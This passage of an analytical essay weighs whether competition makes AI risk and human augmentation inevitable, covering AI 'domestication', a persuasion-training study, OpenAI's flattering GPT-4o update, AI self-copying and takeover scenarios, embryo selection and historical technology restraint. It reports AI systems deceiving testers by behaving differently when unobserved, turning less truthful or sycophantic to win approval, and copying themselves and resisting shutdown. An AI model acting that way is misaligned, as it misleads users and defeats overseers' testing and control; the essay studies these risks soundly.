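Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, was not producing GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Engineers can also foresee some of the effects of a change, so they can make a large improvement at once, whereas natural selection usually works through a series of small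 ones.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that people who choose under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a company knows it would lose most of its customers by releasing a safer model, it has little real choice about which model to release.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

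But a plane crash is obvious, and it harms the airline's own customers. The harm from an AI system may be harder to trace, or may fall on people who neither made nor bought it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general AI has far more uses than an aeroplane, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers do not fully understand how current models work. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes, although they bred some poisonous potatoes. This is only partly reassuring, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe.

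An AI system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, like the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 systems misbehave, 40 of them openly and 10 only when nobody is testing them. If a test catches and removes the 40, 960 systems remain, and the share that misbehave secretly rises only from 1 per cent to 1.04 per cent. For secret misbehaviour to become common, it would have to help systems spread, generation after generation, without the developers noticing.

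Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has yet given a compelling reason to expect this. Hendrycks notes that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because some people misbehave only when they can get away with it. His evidence suggests that testing will not eliminate deceptive systems, but it does not suggest that those systems will take over.

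Boudry and Friederich emphasise that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. If Boudry and Friederich are right about domestication, how AI develops depends on what its breeders want. The breeders are mostly companies, which want systems that people will pay for and keep using.

### Models trained to please an audience

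*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when an audience decides which AI-written messages succeed. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. In each case a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with a short biography, said which they preferred and why.

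El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first used only the versions that most of the audience had preferred. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons. They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims.

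The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain in success is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in success | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
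| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. In one of El and Zou's examples, a model trained with text feedback wrote a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that gave the death toll as 80. The figure in the news story was at least 78.

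The link between success and deception is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, but its sales hardly improved. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Training Llama only on the preferred pitches raised sales by 6.3 points and misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent. Training it with text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misleading pitches by 14.0 per cent.

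The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age, sex and income, instead of by a biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist language again became more common. But false claims in the election messages did not increase on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

The models did become more persuasive to real people. In 925 comparisons, people chose the product description by the trained Llama model 56.2 per cent of the time. El and Zou did not test whether real people reward false claims, and they note that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish such claims. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the fifth premise, that training a model to win approval can make it less truthful but does not always do so.

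El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job under an OpenAI rule. They could still run the election experiment on the open models.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

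OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

This is the pressure that Hendrycks describes, because both the ratings and the trials favoured a model that told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI then removed a version that had scored well, as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do. But it acted after public complaints, so withdrawing the update probably protected its business too. The flattery was also crude enough for people to notice, and a subtler version might have earned the same ratings and stayed in use.

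### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could come to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if people lost control of breeding them. The systems might start copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies differed and competed for money and computing power, selection would favour those best at surviving and spreading. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and allow that it could happen by accident or on purpose.

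Even then, they doubt that evolution would be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their successors much as human engineers do. This may be a good reason not to expect animal-like selfishness, but it offers people little reassurance, since the systems would choose successors for their own purposes.

A system that wanted its successors to keep its goals might try to stop them from changing at all. DNA copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before the cell repairs most of the errors. Computers can copy much more accurately. Suppose a system stores three copies of its program, and each copy has a one in a million chance of being wrong at any given position. If the errors are independent and the system always uses the majority version, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong at that position, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. More efficient methods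 need much less extra storage. If copying introduces no differences, selection has no new variation to act on.

However, exact copying does not remove differences that already exist. If the cautious and fast agents in the earlier example copied themselves perfectly, the fast ones would still catch up after 53 years. Selection would stop only when one kind was left or all the remaining kinds spread at the same rate, and the survivors might not be the ones that served people best. Error correction also does not prevent deliberate changes. A system that redesigns itself to become more capable may alter its goals without making any copying errors.

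Some writers go further and argue that no amount of error correction could stop evolution in a system that maintained itself. They call their argument *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the material a thing is made of. Such a system would consist of many hardware and software parts that needed continual repair and replacement. Some parts would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that produced more parts like them, and these would become more common even if nobody had planned it. Error correction would remove only the harmful variants it could detect, just as the viruses that survive in the body are those the immune system misses.

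According to this argument, the spread of machinery would lead to human extinction because machines and people need such different conditions. Computer parts can withstand temperatures that would kill people, and manufacturing those parts requires extreme heat and a large chemical industry. As the machinery spread, it would gradually shift the environment towards conditions that suit machines.

The argument gives a reason to doubt that error correction would be perfect, but this does not establish its supporters' claim that extinction would be certain. The undetected variants would also have to accumulate faster than anyone could notice and reverse their effects. A system might detect poison in the air even if it could not identify the component that produced it. Supporters reply that people depend on too many subtler conditions for any system to monitor them all. That may be true, but they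 would still need to show that the undetected changes would be large enough to kill everyone.

### A busy world with nobody in it

Evolution could also turn out badly without producing anything that fights or poisons people. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which society becomes ever richer and more complex but loses everything that made it worthwhile.

Both futures begin with "uploads", human minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of the brain. In one future, an upload's mental abilities can be separated and connected to parts of other minds. An upload can then rent a module to do its accounts instead of using its own arithmetic, hire a better module for language, and hire another to make its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end there may be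 no complete minds left, only specialised modules that trade with one another. If none of these modules is conscious, the economy flourishes but benefits nobody.

In the other future, the workers are still conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship were useful to people's ancestors, or at least did not hold them back, but they might not help anyone compete in an economy of uploads. The most successful workers might be those who spent every moment on dull, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

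Bostrom argues against assuming that evolution will keep improving things just because it has in the past, though he does not predict either future. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone looking back over the history of life would be on one of the others. They would see a long record of progress whether such progress was normal or extremely rare.

Bostrom also argues that present conditions are unusual. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep up. Once incomes had fallen to the minimum needed to survive, nobody could afford a hobby that reduced their output. He thinks that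 if competition led this way, only a single world authority could prevent it.

Several steps in this argument are uncertain. Bostrom allows that the most efficient arrangement might be a combination of abilities much like a human mind. He also considers whether play and consciousness might survive as signals. Animals often use extravagant displays to advertise qualities that others cannot see directly, as peacocks do with their tails, and uploads might do something similar. He finds this hard to rule out but gives reasons to doubt it.

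### Gradual disempowerment

Ordinary automation might cause a similar loss without uploads. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

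If AI systems could do all this work, each organisation would have a reason to rely on them more and on people less. A company might replace its staff to cut costs, and a government might then collect most of its taxes from automated companies instead of from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often depend less on their citizens and do less for them. The effects could reinforce one another. People who had lost their economic importance would find it harder to defend their political rights, and a government that did not need them would have less reason to protect their incomes.

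This differs from Hendrycks's account because the AI systems do not have to be selfish, and each could do exactly what its owner asked. It also avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection, because careful breeders might produce obedient systems and still lose their own influence by using them. Selection acts mainly on companies and governments, and favours those that replace people fastest.

The weak point is the claim that people keep their influence only while others need their work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote and have legal rights to their pensions. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Rights that exist before automation might survive it. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, schools and army.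 No country has tested whether such rights would last if almost nobody's work were needed.

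## Does the same argument apply to human augmentation?

People might also try to keep their influence through *human augmentation*, the use of genetic, pharmacological or electronic methods to raise human abilities. The argument for inevitability seems to fit well, since augmentation may be possible, each step may benefit those who take it, and those who refuse may fall behind.

The premise about possibility is easy to accept, because human biology already produces some people who are far more intelligent than average. The rest of the argument depends on the method. Parents can choose among embryos, scientists can edit genes that children will inherit, and surgeons can put electronics into the brain. Both genetic methods are slow. A company can sell a new AI model within weeks of finishing it, but a child from an embryo that parents choose in late 2026 will not turn 20 until 2047.

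### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and clinics have long tested these for chromosome errors and single-gene diseases. A few American companies now also give each embryo a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

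If parents implant the embryo with the highest score instead of an average one from the same batch, their expected gain is

gain = *m* × *r* × *s*.

Here *m* is how far the best of *n* random draws tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The predictor's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between its score and the trait, and *s* is the spread among sibling embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, but the variance of genetic scores among siblings is half that among unrelated people, so *s* is 15/√2, or 10.6 points.

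Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The correlation is the square root of this share, or 0.207, so the formula gives a gain of about 3.4 points for ten embryos (1.54 × 0.207 × 10.6). They also simulated embryos by randomly pairing the genomes of young Greek men, and the average gain was about 3 points. It fell to about 2.5 points with five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle.

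Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing from 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. A polygenic score that explained four times as much of the trait's variance would help more, doubling the gain.

But a score can look better than it is if researchers test it only on unrelated people, because it may pick up differences between families, such as wealth, that do not distinguish one couple's embryos from one another. Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Using the larger figure in the formula would overstate the gain by a factor of 1.7.

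*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* therefore starts from a study of siblings. It takes 14 per cent as the most variation in IQ that this type of polygenic score could ever explain. At that limit, selecting from ten embryos would give a gain of about 6 points. By comparison, one person's IQ score changes by an average of 8 points between two tests a month apart.

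Nucleus claims to have done better already. In September 2026 its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half as large. The company says that its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings. The formula gives these results for the three estimates:

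| Source of the estimate | Variance explained | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, with a 2019 score | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, as a ceiling | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus, with its 2026 score | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

So Nucleus's arithmetic is sound, and the dispute is about how accurate its score is. The score seems to exceed the 14 per cent ceiling partly because the company adjusted its figure for the imprecision of a short intelligence test, while the ceiling is unadjusted. If only 60 per cent of the variance in test results reflected lasting ability, the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to 23 per cent and the gain from ten embryos to 7.9 points.

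*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a paper by the rival company Herasight, provides some support. Herasight tested its own score on 4,642 pairs of siblings and, after a similar adjustment, found a correlation of about 0.45, close to what Nucleus claims. But Herasight kept its scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

Even an accurate score predicts one child's IQ poorly. Karavani and colleagues considered a case where a score explained 15 per cent of the variance in IQ and parents of average IQ chose from ten embryos. On generous assumptions about what else could be predicted, the child's IQ would probably lie between 88 and 125, and there would be a one in four chance that it fell below the population average.

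The effect on a whole country is smaller still. IVF accounts for 2.8 per cent of American births, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026). If every one of those children gained 7 points, the average for all newborns would rise by 0.2 points. Because embryo selection requires IVF, Gwern doubts in *Embryo selection* that more than about 10 per cent of the American population could ever use it. At that level, the average would rise by 0.7 points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, though large ones might build up over several generations.

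American law leaves companies largely free to sell these scores, while British law forbids choosing embryos for physical or cognitive traits. The ban has made such selection harder but hasn't stopped it. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some couples at British clinics were asking for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Choosing among embryos is limited to the best of what the parents' genes happen to produce. Editing could go further because it changes the genes themselves.

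In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene *CCR5* in an attempt to protect the girls from HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had reliable ways to stop a father passing it on. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give protection. Another woman in the experiment later gave birth to a third child.

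Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. In March 2021 implanting an edited embryo became a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly allowed them. No federal law in the United States makes starting such a pregnancy a crime, but since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do so.

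In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their members develop gene therapies that make changes patients do not pass on to their children, and another scandal over heritable editing could damage that work.

The same year, several startups were openly pursuing embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive both said they wanted to prevent disease. Preventive raised about 30 million dollars from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A founder of a third company, Bootstrap Bio, had written in favour of using the technology to raise intelligence. So the search continues despite the bans, as the argument for inevitability requires.

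But it is much less clear that each step is worth taking. Suppose both parents carry one copy of a mutation that causes disease only in a child who inherits two. Each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, so if the couple has five embryos, the chance that all are affected is 1 in 1,024. The couple can almost always find a healthy embryo by testing, without the risks of gene editing. Only a few couples, such as those in which both partners have the disease, could not find one this way.

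Editing for intelligence has a different problem. Suppose each edit added 0.2 IQ points and carried a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. Ten edits would add 2 points and carry a 9.6 per cent risk of harm, while choosing the best of five embryos might add more without any editing. Editing therefore resembles the design in the earlier example that scores 9 but lies beyond a dip. Better tools could remove the dip, but someone has to pay for them before most parents have a reason to use them.

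### Does human cloning disprove the theory?

Human cloning has had longer to spread. In 1996 Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only success in 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported the birth of two cloned monkeys, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. Many countries ban human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on all countries to do so.

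Barnett and colleagues answer that the benefits of cloning would take so long to appear that one generation's refusal to do it doesn't prove much. A rough calculation supports them on the timing. Suppose a country with 50 million workers created 10,000 clones of its most able people each year. The first would start work after about 25 years, and after 50 years about 250,000 would be working, or 0.5 per cent of the workforce. A rival that refused to copy the programme would have plenty of time to see whether it worked and reverse its decision.

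This answer saves the theory by limiting it to technologies that bring large advantages quickly. That excludes embryo selection and heritable editing too, since any large advantage from them would have to wait until a child grows up. Anyone who accepts the answer can no longer use the theory to show that genetically enhanced people are inevitable.

The answer also doesn't explain why parents already pay for embryo selection, which takes as long as cloning to produce a working adult. They want a healthy or gifted child, not an advantage over another country, and those who need IVF have the embryos anyway. Few people want a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, and the failure rates of cloning in animals would be appalling in people. Whether people accept a technology must therefore depend on what they want, what is safe and what their society condemns, as well as on how soon it gives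 a competitive advantage.

### Brain implants

An adult can use a brain implant within months, while cloning takes a generation to produce benefits. If implants ever gave healthy people a large advantage, they would be a much better test of Barnett and colleagues' theory than cloning.

So far, brain implants help patients. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and two years later reported 21 trial participants, including people with paralysis who can move a computer cursor by thinking. Synchron, another American company, has tested a device that doctors insert through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull.

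Implants can also turn attempted speech into text. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost the ability to speak clearly could produce 62 words a minute with one, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. With a large vocabulary, the system got about one word in four wrong. The device was a remarkable gain for her, but for a healthy person it would work less well than a keyboard and require brain surgery.

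This is another dip, although medicine may provide a way across it. Each improvement for patients is profitable in itself, so companies can keep making the devices faster and safer without selling any to healthy people. If an implant eventually became much better than a keyboard, healthy people might want to buy one. The law would then matter, mainly because regulators such as the FDA weigh a device's benefit to patients against its risks, and surgery is hard to justify on someone who has nothing wrong with them. Any ban on enhancement would matter less.

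### The pressure to keep up

Competition might push people towards augmentation even if they would rather nobody used it. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses embryo-screening companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

A gain of 7 IQ points would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 68th. If every child gained 7 points, nobody's rank would change. Parents whose children compete for a fixed number of university places are therefore in much the same position as the two rivals who both build AI although both would prefer to hold back.

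The comparison is incomplete, because intelligence is useful for more than beating other people. A slightly cleverer population might make more discoveries, and everyone could benefit. The premise that competition rewards something other than human benefit is also weaker here, because an enhanced person is still a person who can enjoy the results, and parents usually care about the child they are choosing. But they might favour a trait that helps the child get into a good university over one that makes for a happy life.

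Slow and uncertain payoffs weaken the pressure further. Parents who refuse embryo selection lose nothing in the first years, and they cannot easily tell whether their neighbours' child gained from it. Employers have no reason to prefer a country where the benefits will arrive in twenty years. But a company that refuses to use a better AI model may lose customers within months.

Norms also discourage human augmentation. In December 2025 the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. Freedom Bunker also reports that in September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Objections about whether the tests work may fade if the tests improve, as many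 early objections to IVF faded after the first IVF birth in 1978, but the objection to designing children at all does not depend on how accurate the tests are.

### Is augmentation a form of evolution?

Some supporters of enhancement describe it as the next stage of evolution. Vita-More (2013) writes in *The Plausibility of Transhumanism* that transhumanism, the movement to improve people through technology, seeks "the continued evolution of human life".

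The legal scholar Andrew Askland objected to this language in *The Misnomer of Transhumanism as Directed Evolution* (2011), whose abstract appears in ASU News' *Professor's article published in international journal*. Askland argues that evolution, on most accounts, has no goal, whereas transhumanists have definite goals. They want to break with human evolution rather than manage it, and to engineer a different future. Calling this "evolution" makes the changes sound inevitable, when people would be choosing them and perhaps imposing them on their descendants.

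Brain implants illustrate his point, because children do not inherit them. Natural selection may not favour greater ability either. Bostrom cites research in which university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. If the pattern reflects a real effect of schooling, evolution will not make people cleverer merely because cleverness helps them succeed at work.

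Askland's objection defeats an argument that relies on the word "evolution", but the argument from competition doesn't rely on it. Parents could all choose freely and still feel they had no real alternative. Whether they feel that way depends on how much a child would lose without the enhancement, which is a question about schools and jobs rather than biology.

### Does faster AI make augmentation more or less likely?

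Progress in AI could weaken the case for selecting embryos for intelligence. Sadeghi presented Nucleus's new model with the line "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too", which suggests that people will want augmentation more as AI improves. But if AI can do most intellectual work before 2047, a few extra IQ points will do little for the earnings of a child conceived now. Parents could still want to avoid disease, but that motive is unrelated to keeping up with machines.

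Musk has long argued that implants would help people keep pace with AI, and they could arrive in time. But a faster connection to an AI is useful only if the person adds something. As with human reviewers of AI decisions, a sufficiently capable system may do better alone. An employer would then have no reason to pay for the implant, although a person might still want one for their own benefit.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to make human augmentation possible rather than pointless. They suggest that automated research might one day let people raise their own intelligence and control their emotional states. On this view, enhanced humans would come after advanced AI, and people would seek enhancement because they enjoyed its effects and would have little competitive need for it.

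Fear of AI is another motive for augmenting humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, has proposed stopping its development and using the time to make people smarter, so that they could later build it safely. The halt would have to last until augmentation worked. With embryo selection, that would take at least twenty years, because the children would have to grow up.

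## When have people refused a technology that would have paid?

Yudkowsky's proposal would require governments to forgo a valuable technology for at least twenty years. This would be *deliberate restraint*, a decision not to develop or use a technology that would have benefited the decision-maker. A company that drops a product because nobody would buy it is not showing restraint. A case counts against the argument for inevitability only if the technology works and someone who stood to gain from it refused it for a long time.

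A research group has looked for such cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew out the lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

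### Cooling the planet

Aircraft could spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and could stop or reverse global warming. By the middle of the century, the benefits to the world would be 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year, about a thousand times the cost.

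No single country would receive those trillions. Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at around 10 billion dollars a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company that tried to cool the planet might provoke a backlash and lose some of its markets.

Scientists held geoengineering back at first by treating it as taboo, and before 2006 they published only one or two papers on it a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers then tried to arrange two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so public funders rarely paid for research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment. Governments say they will not act until they know more about the risks,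 but they cannot learn much about them without experiments.

*Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 experts thought geoengineering extremely unlikely to work and warned that the particles might heat the stratosphere and make winters warmer in northern Eurasia. If they are right, governments have refused a technology that would not have benefited them, which takes much less self-control than refusing one that would.

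### Nuclear power

Nuclear power works, and countries have made opposite choices about it. France embraced it after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2008 a new Italian government called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost more than 50 billion euros. It began planning new reactors, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident.

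The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety regulators kept adding requirements, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), Heninger estimates what the country gave up. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose a fifth of this, 800 terawatt-hours, came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and that under different rules nuclear power cost 20 dollars less per megawatt-hour. The saving would be

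800 million megawatt-hours × 20 dollars = 16 billion dollars a year.

Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes 0.03. The switch would therefore prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year.

If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead of coal, it would save little money and prevent only about 2,400 deaths. Coal supplied only 20 per cent of American electricity by 2022, so reaching the larger figures for coal would require replacing every coal plant. Those figures also assume that American builders become as efficient as South Korean ones, whose construction costs are a quarter as high. That would lower the cost of nuclear power to about 60 dollars per megawatt-hour. New wind and large solar plants already produce electricity for less, though not at every hour of the day.

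Closing half of Germany's nuclear plants raised operating costs by 1.6 billion dollars a year, did another 1.8 billion dollars' worth of damage to the climate, and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about 0.2 billion dollars. Germany nevertheless closed its last plants in April 2023.

Refusing a technology can also make it less tempting, which is a form of path dependence. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. When countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs gave countries another reason not to build.

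### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a *human challenge trial*, they infect volunteers on purpose, which requires far fewer people and takes about two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for one. Researchers did not complete a challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines on other evidence.

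In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. He uses an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States 10 to 22 trillion dollars. Assuming the harm was spread evenly over 25 months, he calculates that having vaccines two months earlier would have saved 0.8 to 1.8 trillion dollars and about 100,000 American lives. Comparing deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic instead gives only 20,000 lives, but he considers both figures underestimates.

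The estimate of two months saved is optimistic. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but he also says that preparation takes at least eight months, because they have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and two months of testing would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results anyway. To save much time, researchers would have had to skip some of the preparation and accept more risk to the volunteers.

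Others disagree about the benefit too. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study that estimates the time saved at one to eight months. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke points out that American researchers were able to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine.

Ethics committees, which American law has required since 1974, decide whether such trials may go ahead. People blame a committee's members if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but if they block a trial that would have saved thousands of lives, nobody can identify the people it would have saved. Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, but the committees would have received none of the money and little of the credit, so it was easy for them to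 refuse.

### Who would have received the money?

Korzekwa considers the same point the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases demonstrate strong resistance. The value at stake was hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but it is unclear how much any one decision-maker could have captured. He says the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

Most of the value of nuclear power would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, who do not pay power station owners for it. Vaccine makers already had more orders than they could fill. These cases show that societies can forgo enormous benefits. They are weaker evidence that a company or government would forgo an enormous benefit of its own, as a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) would have to.

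### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists in the 1970s paused research that they themselves wanted to do. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume.

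In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into strict guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how European biologists then helped to loosen them. At a hearing in December 1977, one of their representatives said that Europeans were already doing studies that the American rules still prevented. A month later, a joint workshop of virologists concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978.

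Competition clearly hastened this, but so did evidence. European scientists tested whether joining DNA from a mouse virus to other DNA made it more infectious, and found that it never did. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the original fears were greatly overstated. The case is therefore a poor test of whether scientists would keep to a pause if the danger turned out to be real.

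Commercial pressure continued even during the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) records that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the technique's inventors had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used, apparently by mistake, a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results for some weeks before destroying them.

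The new company Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines. Copying the natural human gene for insulin required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Genentech's scientists built an artificial gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. They used it to make insulin in 1978.

### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

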